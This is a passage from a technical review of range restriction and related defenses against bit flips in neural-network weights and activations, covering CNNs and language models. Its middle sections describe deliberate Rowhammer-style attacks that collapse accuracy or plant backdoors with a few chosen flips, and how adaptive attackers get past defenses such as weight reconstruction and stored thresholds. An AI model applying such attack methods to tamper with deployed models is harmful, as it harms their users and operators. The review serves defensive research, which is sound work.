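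A ResNet18 with Tanh, fine-tuned for five rounds of ImageNet training, had an accuracy of 67.26% in FP32 at a fault rate of 10⁻⁵, while the original network fell to 0.10%, which is chance level. This rate causes about 3,700 flips in a network with 11.7 million weights, about 117 of them in top exponent bits, so the original was practically certain to be damaged.

Without faults, the Tanh version scored 70.33% and the original 69.76%. Only the Tanh version had the extra training, which may explain the gain. A fairer comparison comes from small ResNet20 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy without faults was 92.34% with no function, 92.07% with Tanh and 92.50% with softsign, so the functions barely changed it. At a fault rate of 10⁻⁵, accuracy averaged 38.61% with no function, 89.25% with Tanh and 90.64% with softsign.

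The protection weakens at higher bit-flip rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the ResNet18 with Tanh lost more than half of its accuracy. More than a thousand of its weights would be near 1 or −1 at that rate, still far larger in magnitude than a typical weight of 0.05. Clamping each layer's weights to that layer's own range would leave smaller errors.

Weight scaling, the main proposal in Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's other paper, multiplies all the weights in a layer by a constant c before storage and divides by c after reading. They set c so that the largest stored weight is just below 2:

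c = 1.9999 / (largest weight in the layer)

In a fixed-point format, dividing by c shrinks the change that a bit flip causes. If the format covers −2 to 2, a top-bit flip changes an unscaled weight by 2. In a layer with weights up to 0.5, c is about 4, so the change after division is about 0.5. Per-layer quantization ranges provide the same benefit, so an INT8 network that already uses them would gain little from scaling.

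In floating point, scaling helps only if the top exponent bit stays 0, which keeps the stored number below 2 whichever other bits flip. Dividing by c then gives a weight below 2/c, which is almost exactly the largest weight in the layer. Scaling offers no protection if the top exponent bit flips, and Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assumed in their floating-point tests that it never would. The method therefore needs error correction for that bit or software that resets it.

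The table shows the value that the network would use for an FP32 weight of 0.1 after a flip in the top exponent bit or in the exponent bit worth 4. The weights in its layer reach 0.5.

| Protection | Top exponent bit flips | Bit worth 4 flips |
|---|---|---|
| None, or clipping in training only | 3.4 × 10³⁷ | 1.6 |
| Clamp to ±2 on reading | 2 | 1.6 |
| Clamp to the layer's range on reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
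| Tanh on reading | 1 | 0.92 |
| Reset of the top exponent bit | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Weight scaling | 3.4 × 10³⁷ | 0.006 |
| Weight scaling and reset of the top exponent bit | 0.1 | 0.006 |

Scaling changes the second result because the memory now holds 0.4, in which the bit worth 4 is already 1, so flipping that bit shrinks the weight. The worst remaining flip, in the bit worth 2, would turn the weight from 0.1 into 0.4.

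At a fault rate of 10⁻⁴, an 8-bit fixed-point ResNet50 kept 68.80% accuracy with full scaling, compared with 14.38% for the baseline. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh label the baseline as scaled to a largest weight of 1, but they describe the difference as the whole gain from scaling, so they may have mislabeled an unscaled network. Accuracy dropped sharply when they let the stored weights exceed 2, because the top exponent bit of those weights is 1 and flips in several lower exponent bits can make them enormous.

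To avoid the time spent dividing every weight, the designer of a ReLU network can leave the weights scaled and divide only the final scores by the product of all the constants. This reduced AlexNet's fault-free accuracy from 56.55% to 54.13%, which Fuengfusin and Tamukoh attribute to lost precision. The method does not work with Tanh or the sigmoid, because their outputs do not grow in proportion to their inputs.

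Methods that act when the weights are read correct only flips that happened before the read. If a program clamps the weights once while loading them and then keeps them in memory for weeks, it won't correct later flips. To correct those as well, it has to repeat the clamp regularly or apply it every time the processor fetches a weight.

### Other tasks and larger models

Narrowing the range of the weights does not always help. When Ma and Bloom trained regression networks, they penalized neurons whose largest weight was far above their average weight, partly so that their repair method would not mistake healthy outliers for faults. Removing the penalty made almost no difference. With the penalty, the extra error from faults averaged 71% of that in an unprotected network, compared with 70% without the penalty.

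This fits Stutz and colleagues' explanation of why clipping works. A regression network is trained to match a target number and gains nothing from ever larger outputs, so limiting its weights puts less pressure on it to spread its prediction across many of them. Ma and Bloom's penalty was also mild, and they already used a separate range for each channel. The result is reason to test weight clipping before relying on it outside classification, but it does not show that a firm limit would fail.

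Other recent work treats the few most sensitive weights separately. *LEAN* (2026) trains a network to have fewer highly sensitive weights, then gives those weights more bits. It compares this with SpQR and SqueezeLLM, two formats that keep a small set of outlier or sensitive weights at higher precision inside a low-bit model. Removing outliers from the shared range should also reduce the damage from flips in the other weights. But if the format stores the outliers in floating point, their exponent bits need separate protection.

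Retraining a large language model with a weight limit would take a lot of compute, so methods that work on already trained weights are more practical. Ko and colleagues tested their RangeGuard memory controller on Llama-3.2-1B. The model stayed accurate up to a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ and lost only a little accuracy at 10⁻⁵. The model has about 1.2 billion weights of 16 bits each, so a rate of 10⁻⁶ means roughly 20,000 flips. RangeGuard lets through any flip that leaves a number within its original range, so the result suggests that a language model can tolerate thousands of small weight errors as long as none of them is large.

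## What bounds achieve against a deliberate attacker

An accidental bit flip can land anywhere, so an average describes its effect fairly. A deliberate attacker chooses the flips that do the most harm, so averages over random flips are a poor guide, and the relevant measure is how many flips the attacker needs.

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) found that chosen bit flips did far more damage than random ones. They flipped sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers. Ten chosen flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of the networks, while even 100,000 random flips did no consistent damage in many of them.

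Random testing would almost never find such bits. The weights of ResNet-50 take up more than 800 million bits in FP32. At a fault rate of 10⁻⁶, a test run flips about 800 of them, but only one run in a trillion flips both bits of a particular pair.

Each extra flip makes an attack harder, because most memory cells resist tampering. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* that only about 0.036% of the cells in one memory could flip at all. They estimated that an attacker would almost certainly find a 4-kilobyte block of that memory where one required bit could flip. The chance fell to 3% for two required bits in the same block and to 0.003% for three. The number of flips is only a rough measure of difficulty, though, since their positions matter too.

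Some attackers want to collapse the network's accuracy, while others want to plant a backdoor. A network with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and then produces the answer the attacker wants. Tol and colleagues planted one in a ResNet-20 on real hardware by flipping ten of its 2.2 million bits. The network then gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of the images with the trigger. It still classified about 90% of ordinary images correctly, so a designer who measured only accuracy under attack would see almost nothing wrong.

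### Weight reconstruction

Jingtao Li and colleagues proposed weight reconstruction at the 2020 Design Automation Conference as a defense against chosen flips. The network recomputes its weights from the stored ones at inference. According to Tol and colleagues, who re-tested the method with its inventors' code, this distributes the effect of a flip over other weights and so reduces the overall damage. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

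1. Divide each layer's weights into small groups.
2. Calculate the average of each group.
3. Subtract the average from each weight and round the difference to a coarse step.
4. Clip any difference that exceeds a set limit, then add the average back.

Suppose a group holds the weights 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.00, the step is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. The weights average 0.10 and differ from it by 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so reconstruction returns the original weights exactly. If the top bit of the last weight flips in an 8-bit layer with a range of ±0.5, that weight changes from 0.00 to about −0.50 and the group's average falls to −0.025.

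| Original weight | Stored weight | Difference from average | After rounding and clipping | Reconstructed weight | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.2 | 0.175 | −0.125 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.075 | −0.1 | −0.125 | −0.025 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.175 | −0.025 |
| 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.475 | −0.2 | −0.225 | −0.225 |

The largest error falls from 0.50 to 0.225, but the three weights that were correct are now slightly wrong. The benefit depends on the inputs. If only the fourth input is active, the error in the neuron's sum falls by more than half. If all four inputs are equal, the errors add up to 0.40, only a fifth less than before.

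Clipping provides most of the correction in this example. Without rounding and clipping, adding the average back would return the faulty weights. Weight reconstruction is therefore a kind of range restriction in which each group has its own bounds, centered on its average.

These bounds do little against a change of sign. If 0.30 becomes −0.30 in the same group, the average drops to −0.05 and the lower bound to −0.25. The reconstructed weight is −0.25, so the error is 0.55 instead of 0.60.

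With real weights, rounding and clipping also change uncorrupted values. *DNN-Defender* (2023) argues that methods like weight reconstruction need training that takes a lot of computation or reduce the network's performance.

### When the attacker knows about the reconstruction

Tol and colleagues attacked a ResNet-32 with and without weight reconstruction. They tested one attack planned for the undefended network and another planned for the defended network by an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and chooses flips that get past it.

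| Network and attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.46% | 97.77% |
| Reconstruction, attacker unaware of it | 32.89% | 91.02% |
| Reconstruction, adaptive attacker | 94.04% | 89.51% |

Reconstruction blocked most of the backdoor's effect only when the attacker did not plan for it. Reconstruction recomputes the weights by a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule can work out which weights the network will use.

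The accuracy of 97.77% in the first row is probably a misprint, because the paper's conclusion gives 92.95% as the highest accuracy after an attack. The table therefore can't be used to measure how much the defense lowers accuracy. Tol and colleagues used 95 flips against the undefended network but don't say how many the adaptive attack used, so reconstruction may still have forced the attacker to flip more bits.

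They also tested reconstruction against backdoors, which it was not designed to stop. It was designed to limit the loss of accuracy, and a backdoor leaves accuracy nearly intact. The result is strong evidence against relying on reconstruction to stop backdoors, but it doesn't show how well the method limits an adaptive attack on accuracy.

### Training against chosen flips

Weight clipping, which worked well against random flips, also helps against chosen ones. Stutz and colleagues compared it with random bit error training and with a third method, adversarial bit error training. In this method, each training step also runs the network with the most harmful flips that an attack can find within a fixed budget. The aim is to find weights w that minimize the worst case:

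minimize over w: the largest loss(w′), where w′ differs from w in at most ε bits

The attack can flip at most ε bits in total and at most one bit per weight. As in training with random flips, the attacks start only after the network has been partly trained. The loss with attacked weights can be ten or even a hundred times the normal loss, so Stutz and colleagues also limit the size of the gradients.

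The experiments used 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10, with the worst result kept from 80 attack runs. All three defended networks in the table had their weights clipped at 0.05.

| Training | Error without flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping only | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
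| Clipping and random flips | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Clipping alone keeps the network usable after 160 flips that would otherwise make it useless. But 320 flips chosen by an attacker raised the clipped network's error to 60.76%, while about 440,000 random flips left it at 7.18%.

Training on chosen flips is only clearly better than training on random ones at 320 flips. Stutz and colleagues had expected random flips to help less, because training on random changes to input images generally doesn't prepare a network for deliberately chosen ones. They attribute the result to the number of flips. Training at a 2% fault rate exposes the network to about 880,000 flips at a time, about 110,000 of them in top bits.

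A larger attack budget in training did not help on CIFAR-10 because training became too difficult. The network in the last row was trained against 160 flips and had lost most of its protection by 480 flips.

Results on other datasets varied with the dataset and the number of flips. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 80 flips chosen by the attacker raised the error of a clipped network to 85.09%. Training with random flips cut this to 10.13%. At 240 flips, the error was 81.16% with random training and 31.23% with the best version of adversarial training. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training kept the error at 61.06% after 160 flips, compared with 82.94% for clipping alone, but every method's error exceeded 96% at 240 flips.

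A network's measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. At 320 bit flips, the clipped network had an error of 24.96% under the older attack by Rakin and colleagues and 60.76% under the stronger attack by Stutz and colleagues. A better attack could raise the error further.

How well clipping protects a network also depends on the type of normalization. After 160 flips from the older attack, the clipped network's error was 89.48% with batch normalization, compared with 14.84% with group normalization. Clipping may therefore give very little protection to a network that uses batch normalization.

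He et al. (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, went further and restricted weights to two values or pushed them into two clusters. An attacker then needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin a ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many to ruin a VGG-11. Stutz and colleagues report that the defended ResNet-20 took 541 flips, which implies about 28 without the defense. They add that a later attack, *T-BFA* (2020), needed only 35 flips against the defense, hardly more than the earlier attack had needed against the undefended network.

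Tol and colleagues had more success with these restrictions against backdoors. Clustering the weights of a ResNet-32 made it hard to plant an effective backdoor while keeping the network accurate. With 112 flips, they could either keep accuracy at 89.66% with a backdoor success rate of 43.42%, or reach 98.49% success with an accuracy of 9.9%. They could not plant a working backdoor in a network with two-valued weights within the number of flips they considered realistic, but such networks are less accurate even without an attack.

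### Flips that stay within the range

The main objection to range restriction as a defense is that an attacker can do damage with values that are within range. The weights of an 8-bit network are already range-restricted, yet Rakin and colleagues needed only 13 bit flips to destroy the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18.

Attacks usually flip a weight's top bit, which moves the weight furthest within the range that remains. *DeepNcode* (2024) tallies the results of three attacks on 8-bit networks and finds that 80.4% of the 158,310 altered weights had their top bit flipped. In 4-bit networks, the share was 71.4%.

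In floating point, flipping a weight's sign bit changes 0.3 to −0.3. If a layer's bounds are −B and B, a weight within them stays within them after a sign flip. The flip can still change the weight by as much as 2B, twice the change from flipping the top bit of a weight in an 8-bit layer with the same range.

In tests by Galil and colleagues, two sign flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. A single flip in Mask R-CNN, which locates objects in pictures, lowered its average precision for bounding boxes from 0.38 to 0.01. Among 8-bit image classifiers, one flip removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy, two ruined VGG-11 and MobileNet-V2, and four ruined a vision transformer.

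Large language models can be just as fragile. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model with 30 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 0% on a set of 50 mathematics problems after two sign flips. With 27 random sign flips, it still solved 70%. The set is small, but chance does not explain the collapse to 0%, because the model repeated one sentence over and over instead of solving the problems.

The model sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts, known as experts, and the two flips were in two different experts. Galil and colleagues think the damage spreads beyond those experts because the corrupted results enter the stored context, which every later token draws on.

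Several methods that bound or shrink weight errors let sign flips through. For example, if weights are scaled by a constant c, a weight of 0.3 is stored as 0.3c, and a sign flip changes it to −0.3c, which is scaled back to −0.3. Galil and colleagues confirmed that scaling did not reduce the damage from sign flips. Tanh, arctangent and softsign also let sign flips through, because negating their input negates their output.

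### Why activation bounds can miss a sign flip

An activation bound takes effect after a sign flip only if the flip pushes some activation above its normal maximum. A sign flip need not do this, as a simple edge detector shows. The filter compares two rows of pixels, with weights 1, 2 and 1 on the upper row and −1, −2 and −1 on the lower one. With brightness between 0 and 1, the output reaches its maximum of 4 where the upper row is fully bright and the lower row fully dark, and it is 0 wherever brightness is uniform.

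If the sign of the −2 flips, an evenly bright area gives 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 4. Evenly bright areas, such as a wall or the sky, now produce the same output as the strongest edges did before the flip. A threshold of 4 lets these values through. Only unusual patches exceed it, such as one that is bright everywhere except in the lower corners, which gives 6.

If the upper 2 becomes −2 instead, an evenly bright area gives −4, which ReLU turns into an ordinary 0. A bright area above a dark one also gives 0, so the filter misses the edges it used to detect. No upper bound can detect this error, because it makes the activation too small rather than too large.

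A tighter threshold for each neuron would not help in this example, because 4 is a normal output for this filter and only its frequency is abnormal. The detector that Geissler and colleagues built from sums of whole feature maps would be more likely to catch the attack, since the filter's total output rises sharply on bright images. But a detector of this kind needs its own tests against deliberately chosen flips, because an attacker who knows how it works could look for changes that leave the sums nearly normal.

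### Backdoors from a single flip

Some attacks need only one bit flip and hardly affect accuracy. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, which plants a backdoor in a network with 32-bit floating-point weights. On average across four image datasets, including ImageNet, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.6% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06%.

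In their example, the flip changes a weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises the activation that this weight multiplies from 0.1 to 10. The product is then 15, which is large enough to determine the network's output. Without the trigger, the flip raises the product only from 0.075 to 0.15, so the network keeps its accuracy.

Bounds could catch parts of this attack. Clamping all weights to ±2 leaves the altered weight of 1.5 unchanged, but clamping the last layer to its own range can reduce it. If the largest healthy weight in that layer is 0.8, the clamp reduces 1.5 to 0.8 and the product is 8, only slightly above the 7.5 that the same trigger would produce without a flip. If the layer has a healthy weight of 1.6, the clamp doesn't change the altered weight.

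An activation bound might also weaken the trigger. If the neuron normally never exceeds 3, saturation cuts its activation from 10 to 3 and the product from 15 to 4.5. Ranger could do this because it checks ranges before the last layer. However, a single threshold for the whole layer may be far too high, and an adaptive attacker would look for a trigger that stays below it. These figures only illustrate how bounds would act on one example and don't replace a test against an attacker who knows the bounds.

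A weight bound can catch even fewer malicious bit flips in a quantized network. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, planted backdoors in quantized networks, including a vision transformer, by flipping one bit in each. The average success rate was 98.9%, and the average loss of accuracy rounded to 0.0%.

### Scale factors

An 8-bit network also uses a scale factor to bring each layer's sums back into the 8-bit range, so an attacker can disturb the whole layer by flipping one bit of that factor. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) gives the example of a scale factor of 134 that becomes 6 when its top bit flips.

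Their hardware divides each sum by the scale factor, so the results become about 22 times too large. A sum of 5,360 should give 40 but now gives 893, which the hardware saturates to 127, the largest 8-bit value. Any result that should be beyond about ±5 ends up at one of the two limits. The layer's outputs are all still within bounds, but they have lost most of the information they should carry.

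Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of each layer's scale factor in an 8-bit ResNet-18, one layer at a time. In more than half of the layers, this flip reduced ImageNet accuracy from 72.2% to chance. In ResNet-50, 35% of these flips reduced accuracy to chance. Flips in some other layers reduced accuracy less, which Gongye and Fei attribute to the connections that carry data around those layers.

They doubt that activation limits such as Ranger would extend easily to faulty scale factors, because one flip affects all the channels in a layer at once and can make activations smaller rather than larger. If a scale factor of 6 became 134, an activation that should be 40 would shrink to about 2. They offer no experimental evidence for this argument, but the arithmetic supports it.

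Unlike an activation, a scale factor has one correct value, which the designer knows in advance. A copy or a checksum can therefore protect it far better than any range limit. Gongye and Fei recommend keeping three copies of the whole model if resources allow, and otherwise using error-correcting codes on every four bytes.

### When the attacker changes the thresholds

An attacker can also flip bits in the stored thresholds. Unlike weights, many thresholds are larger than 2, so their top exponent bit is 1 and flipping it makes them tiny. The table shows three thresholds in FP32:

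| Threshold | After a flip in the top exponent bit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁸ | All the layer's activations become practically zero |
| 1.5 | NaN | A check for values above the threshold never triggers |
| 0.8 | 2.7 × 10³⁸ | A check for values above the threshold practically never triggers |

In the first case, saturation wipes out the layer just as zeroing does, so the defense against single flips adds a new way for one flip to destroy the network. In the other two cases, healthy activations pass as before, so nothing visible happens, but the protection is gone and a second flip in a weight can do its full damage.

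Random fault injection would rarely expose this weakness. Ahmadilivani's tests included flips in the thresholds, but a dozen layer thresholds take up only about 400 bits. At a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, roughly one run in 800 would flip any of those bits.

The nearest evidence on deliberately chosen flips in the rest of the model file comes from Gongye and Fei, who flipped every bit of a small 8-bit network compiled for a commercial accelerator, one at a time. About a fifth of the flips caused a crash, a frozen system or a severe loss of accuracy. The share was only 0.33% for bits that stored weights and biases, but between 22% and 35% for bits in the program code for the three layers. The compiler had written the scale factors directly into this code, and it could do the same with thresholds.

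Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that existing defenses against bit-flip attacks could not protect models compiled into standalone programs, because attackers can target the program itself. A designer who adds range checks therefore has to protect both the thresholds and the code that performs the checks. If the network keeps three copies of each layer threshold, an attacker has to alter two of them in the same way, but the copies don't help if a flip in the code can skip the comparison.

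### What bounds add to other defenses

Defenders of range restriction can accept all of this and still argue that bounds take away the attacker's easiest options. The evidence for that is good in floating-point networks. Galil and colleagues also attacked three language models through the top exponent bit, and a single chosen flip reduced each of them to 0% on the mathematics problems. Sign flips took more effort:

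| Model | Chosen exponent flips | Chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1 | 17 |

The sign flips in the table removed all the accuracy of the first and third models and 95.3% of the second's. All three models were unprotected, so the last column is only an estimate of what an attacker would need once a bound blocks the exponent flips. The estimate also depends on the type of bound, because a clamp, unlike a reset of the top exponent bit, leaves an error that may still do harm.

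Bounds that force an attacker to flip two bits instead of one will hardly stop someone with precise control over the memory, but they help more against a less precise attacker. A single random exponent flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%, while 100 random sign flips only lowered the Nemotron model from 94% to 92%. Once bounds limit the damage from exponent flips, an attacker has to know which bits matter and be able to flip them.

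For 8-bit networks, the evidence that bounds make attacks harder comes mainly from weight clipping. After 160 chosen bit flips, the unclipped CIFAR-10 network was useless, while the clipped one still classified about 80% of images correctly. These attacks targeted accuracy in small image classifiers, so the results are not evidence that clipping stops a backdoor.

Integrity checks such as checksums can detect bit flips that bounds miss because the changed value stays within range. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the weights into groups, stores a short checksum for each, and checks the groups against these checksums at inference. If a group fails, it sets all the weights in that group to zero. In a ResNet-18, it detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips that an attacker chose.

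RADAR's checksums cover only the weights' most significant bits. Tol and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid those bits, and estimate that checking every bit would add about 40% to the running time of a ResNet-20. Bounds limit how much a flip in an unchecked bit can change a weight. For example, clipping a layer's weights to ±0.1 instead of ±0.5 reduces the change from a flip in the second-highest bit from about 0.25 to about 0.05. Checksums and clipping may not combine this neatly in a whole network, but both reduce the damage an attacker can do.

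A designer can also give extra protection to the few weights that matter most. Galil and colleagues ranked the weights with their own method, shielded those at the top, and ran the older attack by Rakin and colleagues with up to ten flips. The table shows the average share of accuracy that each network lost:

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
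| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |
| Vision transformer | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |

Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% stops the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost almost half its accuracy. An adaptive attacker would also target the unprotected 99%, so the results for the other networks may overstate the protection.

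Another approach is to make it harder for an attacker to flip a chosen bit. *DNN-Defender* does this by moving data inside the memory, and reports that targeted attacks then do no more damage than random ones. Bounds complement such a defense because they handle random flips best. A floating-point network would still need them, because even a random flip can hit a top exponent bit.

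## Bounding activations in transformers and language models

Researchers developed most activation bounds on image classifiers, where an activation function follows nearly every layer. Language models and many newer vision models are transformers, which have far fewer activation functions, so bounding only those functions leaves most of a transformer unchecked.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, about 30 of them in a language model with several billion weights. Each block has two parts.

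The first part, attention, lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a token. Three linear layers, which multiply and add but have no activation function, compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The model multiplies a token's query by the keys of the tokens so far, scales the results down, and passes them through softmax, which turns them into proportions that add up to 1. It mixes the values in those proportions, and a fourth linear layer, the output projection, processes the result.

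The other part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In models such as OPT, a linear layer expands the list of numbers, an activation function transforms it, and another linear layer shrinks it. Llama and Qwen models have two expanding layers, gate and up, side by side. Only the gate layer's output goes through the activation function. The model then multiplies the activated output by the up layer's output, and a down layer shrinks the result.

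Each part adds its result to its input through a residual connection, which preserves the input even if the part contributes nothing useful.

### Why the recipe for image models fails

Ranger bounds values at activation functions, but an OPT block has only one activation function for its six linear layers. An error from a bit flip in a linear layer's output can therefore pass through several layers before a bound is applied.

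Language models also produce very large activations when no fault has occurred. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a protection method of the same name, reports that in one block of the chat model Vicuna-7B, most outputs of the down layer were close to zero but a few ran into the thousands. A bound that removes these values can change the model's answer.

Setting bounds also requires sample data. Ranger's procedure uses about 20% of the training data, which is often unavailable for language models, and users can enter any kind of text. Sun and colleagues tested bounds set on text that differed from the model's inputs. They gave OPT-6.7B questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, with bounds taken from chatbot prompts, tweets, programming problems or translations. Even without bit flips, the model lost between 1.09% and 1.81% of its correct answers with these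 bounds.

The size of that loss is uncertain. The test used only 50 questions, so one wrong answer should count as 2%, and Sun and colleagues do not explain how they got smaller figures.

They compare the loss with the 0.92% to 3.03% of answers that a single bit flip makes wrong in an unprotected model. This comparison overstates the benefit of the bounds, because bit flips are rare. Even if the bounds prevented every such error, flips would have to occur in more than a third of all inferences for the bounds to offset the loss.

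### Global Clipper and MaxiMals

The first adaptations were for vision transformers. In *Global Clipper*, Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) studied models that locate objects in pictures. A single bit flip in an attention layer of one model, DINO-DETR, could make it confidently detect objects that weren't there. Existing range restriction removed only some of these ghost objects.

Global Clipper bounds the linear layers in attention as well as the activation functions. It does not restrict softmax, because doing so would impair the attention block. It sets out-of-range values, infinities and NaNs to zero.

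Sved and colleagues flipped only sign and exponent bits. They counted an image as faulty if the flip changed the number of false or missed detections, or if it produced an infinity or NaN. In DINO-DETR, Global Clipper reduced the share of faulty images to nearly 0% for activation faults and to below about 3% for weight faults.

Zeroing did less well in a related model, Lite-DETR. Sved and colleagues kept it at the activation functions but switched to saturation in the linear layers. This hybrid reduced the share of faulty pictures under activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. They attribute the difference to Lite-DETR's architecture without going into detail. One possible reason is that a ReLU neuron normally outputs zero when its feature is absent, while a linear layer has no such default value.

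*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2024) introduces MaxiMals, which bounds the output of each attention module and each MLP. An error inside either one is not bounded until it reaches that module's output. Roquet and colleagues studied 12 vision transformers with more than 70 hours of neutron-beam experiments and more than 600 hours of fault simulation, and report that MaxiMals corrects 90.7% of critical failures.

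### Which layers FT2 bounds

To design FT2, a method for language models, Sun and colleagues first tested which linear layers need their own bounds. They bounded every linear layer in GPTJ-6B except one type at a time, flipped bits in all of them, and measured how often the answer was wrong (the SDC rate). The rate was 0.29% to 0.38% when they left the query, key or first MLP layers unbounded, and 0.75% to 1.82% when they left out the value layers, output projections or second MLP layers.

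They used this pattern to derive a rule for identifying critical layers without experiments. A layer is critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next linear layer. The table shows the rule's results for both types of block, along with Sun and colleagues' tally of which layers each method bounds. Ranger bounds none of these layers.

| Linear layer | What follows it | Critical | Global Clipper | MaxiMals | FT2 |
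|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Scaling | No | No | No | No |
| Value | Mixing by attention shares | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output projection | Residual connection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First MLP layer, or gate | Activation function | No | No | No | No |
| Up | Multiplication by the gate's output | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Second MLP layer, or down | Residual connection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

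Part of the explanation is that flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 number has different effects depending on the number's magnitude. In an example from Sun and colleagues, 0.01673 becomes 1,096, while 1.586 becomes NaN. Critical layers mostly produce values between −1 and 1, which the flip makes much larger. The query, key and first MLP layers produce many values with a magnitude between 1 and 2, which the flip turns into NaN.

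A NaN is easier to repair than a huge number. If a check replaces the NaN with zero, the model loses the affected part's contribution, but the residual connection still carries the earlier information forward. A huge number would dominate the sum when added to that information.

Sun and colleagues also argue that scaling and activation functions shrink the huge values, but this effect seems too weak to explain the result. In Llama2-7B, the scaling divides values by about 11, whereas flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 number can multiply it by 65,536. Common activation functions pass large positive values almost unchanged.

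Softmax probably matters more for the query and key layers. Its outputs cannot exceed 1, so a corrupted query can at worst make the model attend to the wrong tokens. The check on the next layer probably protects the first MLP layer. The rule is therefore a good guide to where FT2 needs checks, but not to which layers are safe in a model without checks.

### Bounds from the first token

To avoid profiling in advance, FT2 takes its bounds from the conversation itself:

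1. While the model reads the prompt and generates its first token, FT2 records the smallest and largest output of each critical layer.
2. It multiplies both numbers by 2.
3. For every later token, it cuts out-of-range values back to these widened bounds and replaces NaN with zero.

If a layer's outputs run from −3 to 5 during the first token, the bounds become −6 and 10. If a bit flip then turns an output of 0.01673 into 1,096, that output is clipped to 10.

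This works because each later token depends on the same prompt, so the activations tend to stay in a similar range. But one prompt is a small sample, so the recorded bounds can be too narrow. Sun and colleagues found that, without widening, the bounds clipped normal values and made Qwen2-7B give more wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than it did with no protection. Widening the bounds by a factor of 1.25 removed most of the problem, and factors up to 2.5 worked about equally well.

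Like Ranger, FT2 uses saturation because zeroing would erase healthy values just above a bound. Erasing them would do more harm in language models, where these values can be much larger.

Huge activations also loosen the bounds, which saturation doesn't fix. FT2 stores only one pair of bounds per layer, so a layer with a fault-free activation of 4,000 gets an upper bound of 8,000. A bit flip in that layer that turns 0.01673 into 1,096 then goes undetected. Giving the few channels with large values their own bounds would catch it.

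### How well FT2 worked

Sun and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters from the OPT, GPT-J, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2 families. They used the question-answering datasets SQuAD 2.0 and XTREME for all seven, and GSM8K for the two models that could solve its maths problems. For each dataset, they chose 50 questions that the models answered correctly when no bit was flipped, and ran each question 500 times with a fault in a random place.

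Each fault flipped one random bit, two bits, or one exponent bit. The experiments, including those on critical layers, used more than 11 million injected faults. An answer counted as SDC only if its meaning was wrong, so harmless changes in wording didn't count.

FT2 lowered the SDC rate by 92.92% on average. These are the averages across all models, datasets and fault types:

| Method | Average SDC rate |
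|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | 0.81% |
| FT2 | 0.25% |
| FT2 with bounds profiled on 20% of the training data | 0.204% |

The last two rows are close, so bounds from a single prompt work nearly as well as bounds from thousands of examples. Most of FT2's lead over MaxiMals must therefore come from its choice of layers and how it corrects values. MaxiMals did worst on Llama2-7B and the two Qwen2 models, which all have the up layer, which MaxiMals doesn't check.

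With exponent-bit flips in Llama2-7B on GSM8K, the SDC rate was 0.19% with FT2 and 1.25% with Global Clipper, the best older method in that test. In the hardest case, OPT-2.7B on XTREME, FT2 reduced the rate from 9.79% to 0.27%.

The comparison is imperfect because Sun and colleagues had to reimplement MaxiMals and Global Clipper, whose code was not public, and because both methods were meant for vision models.

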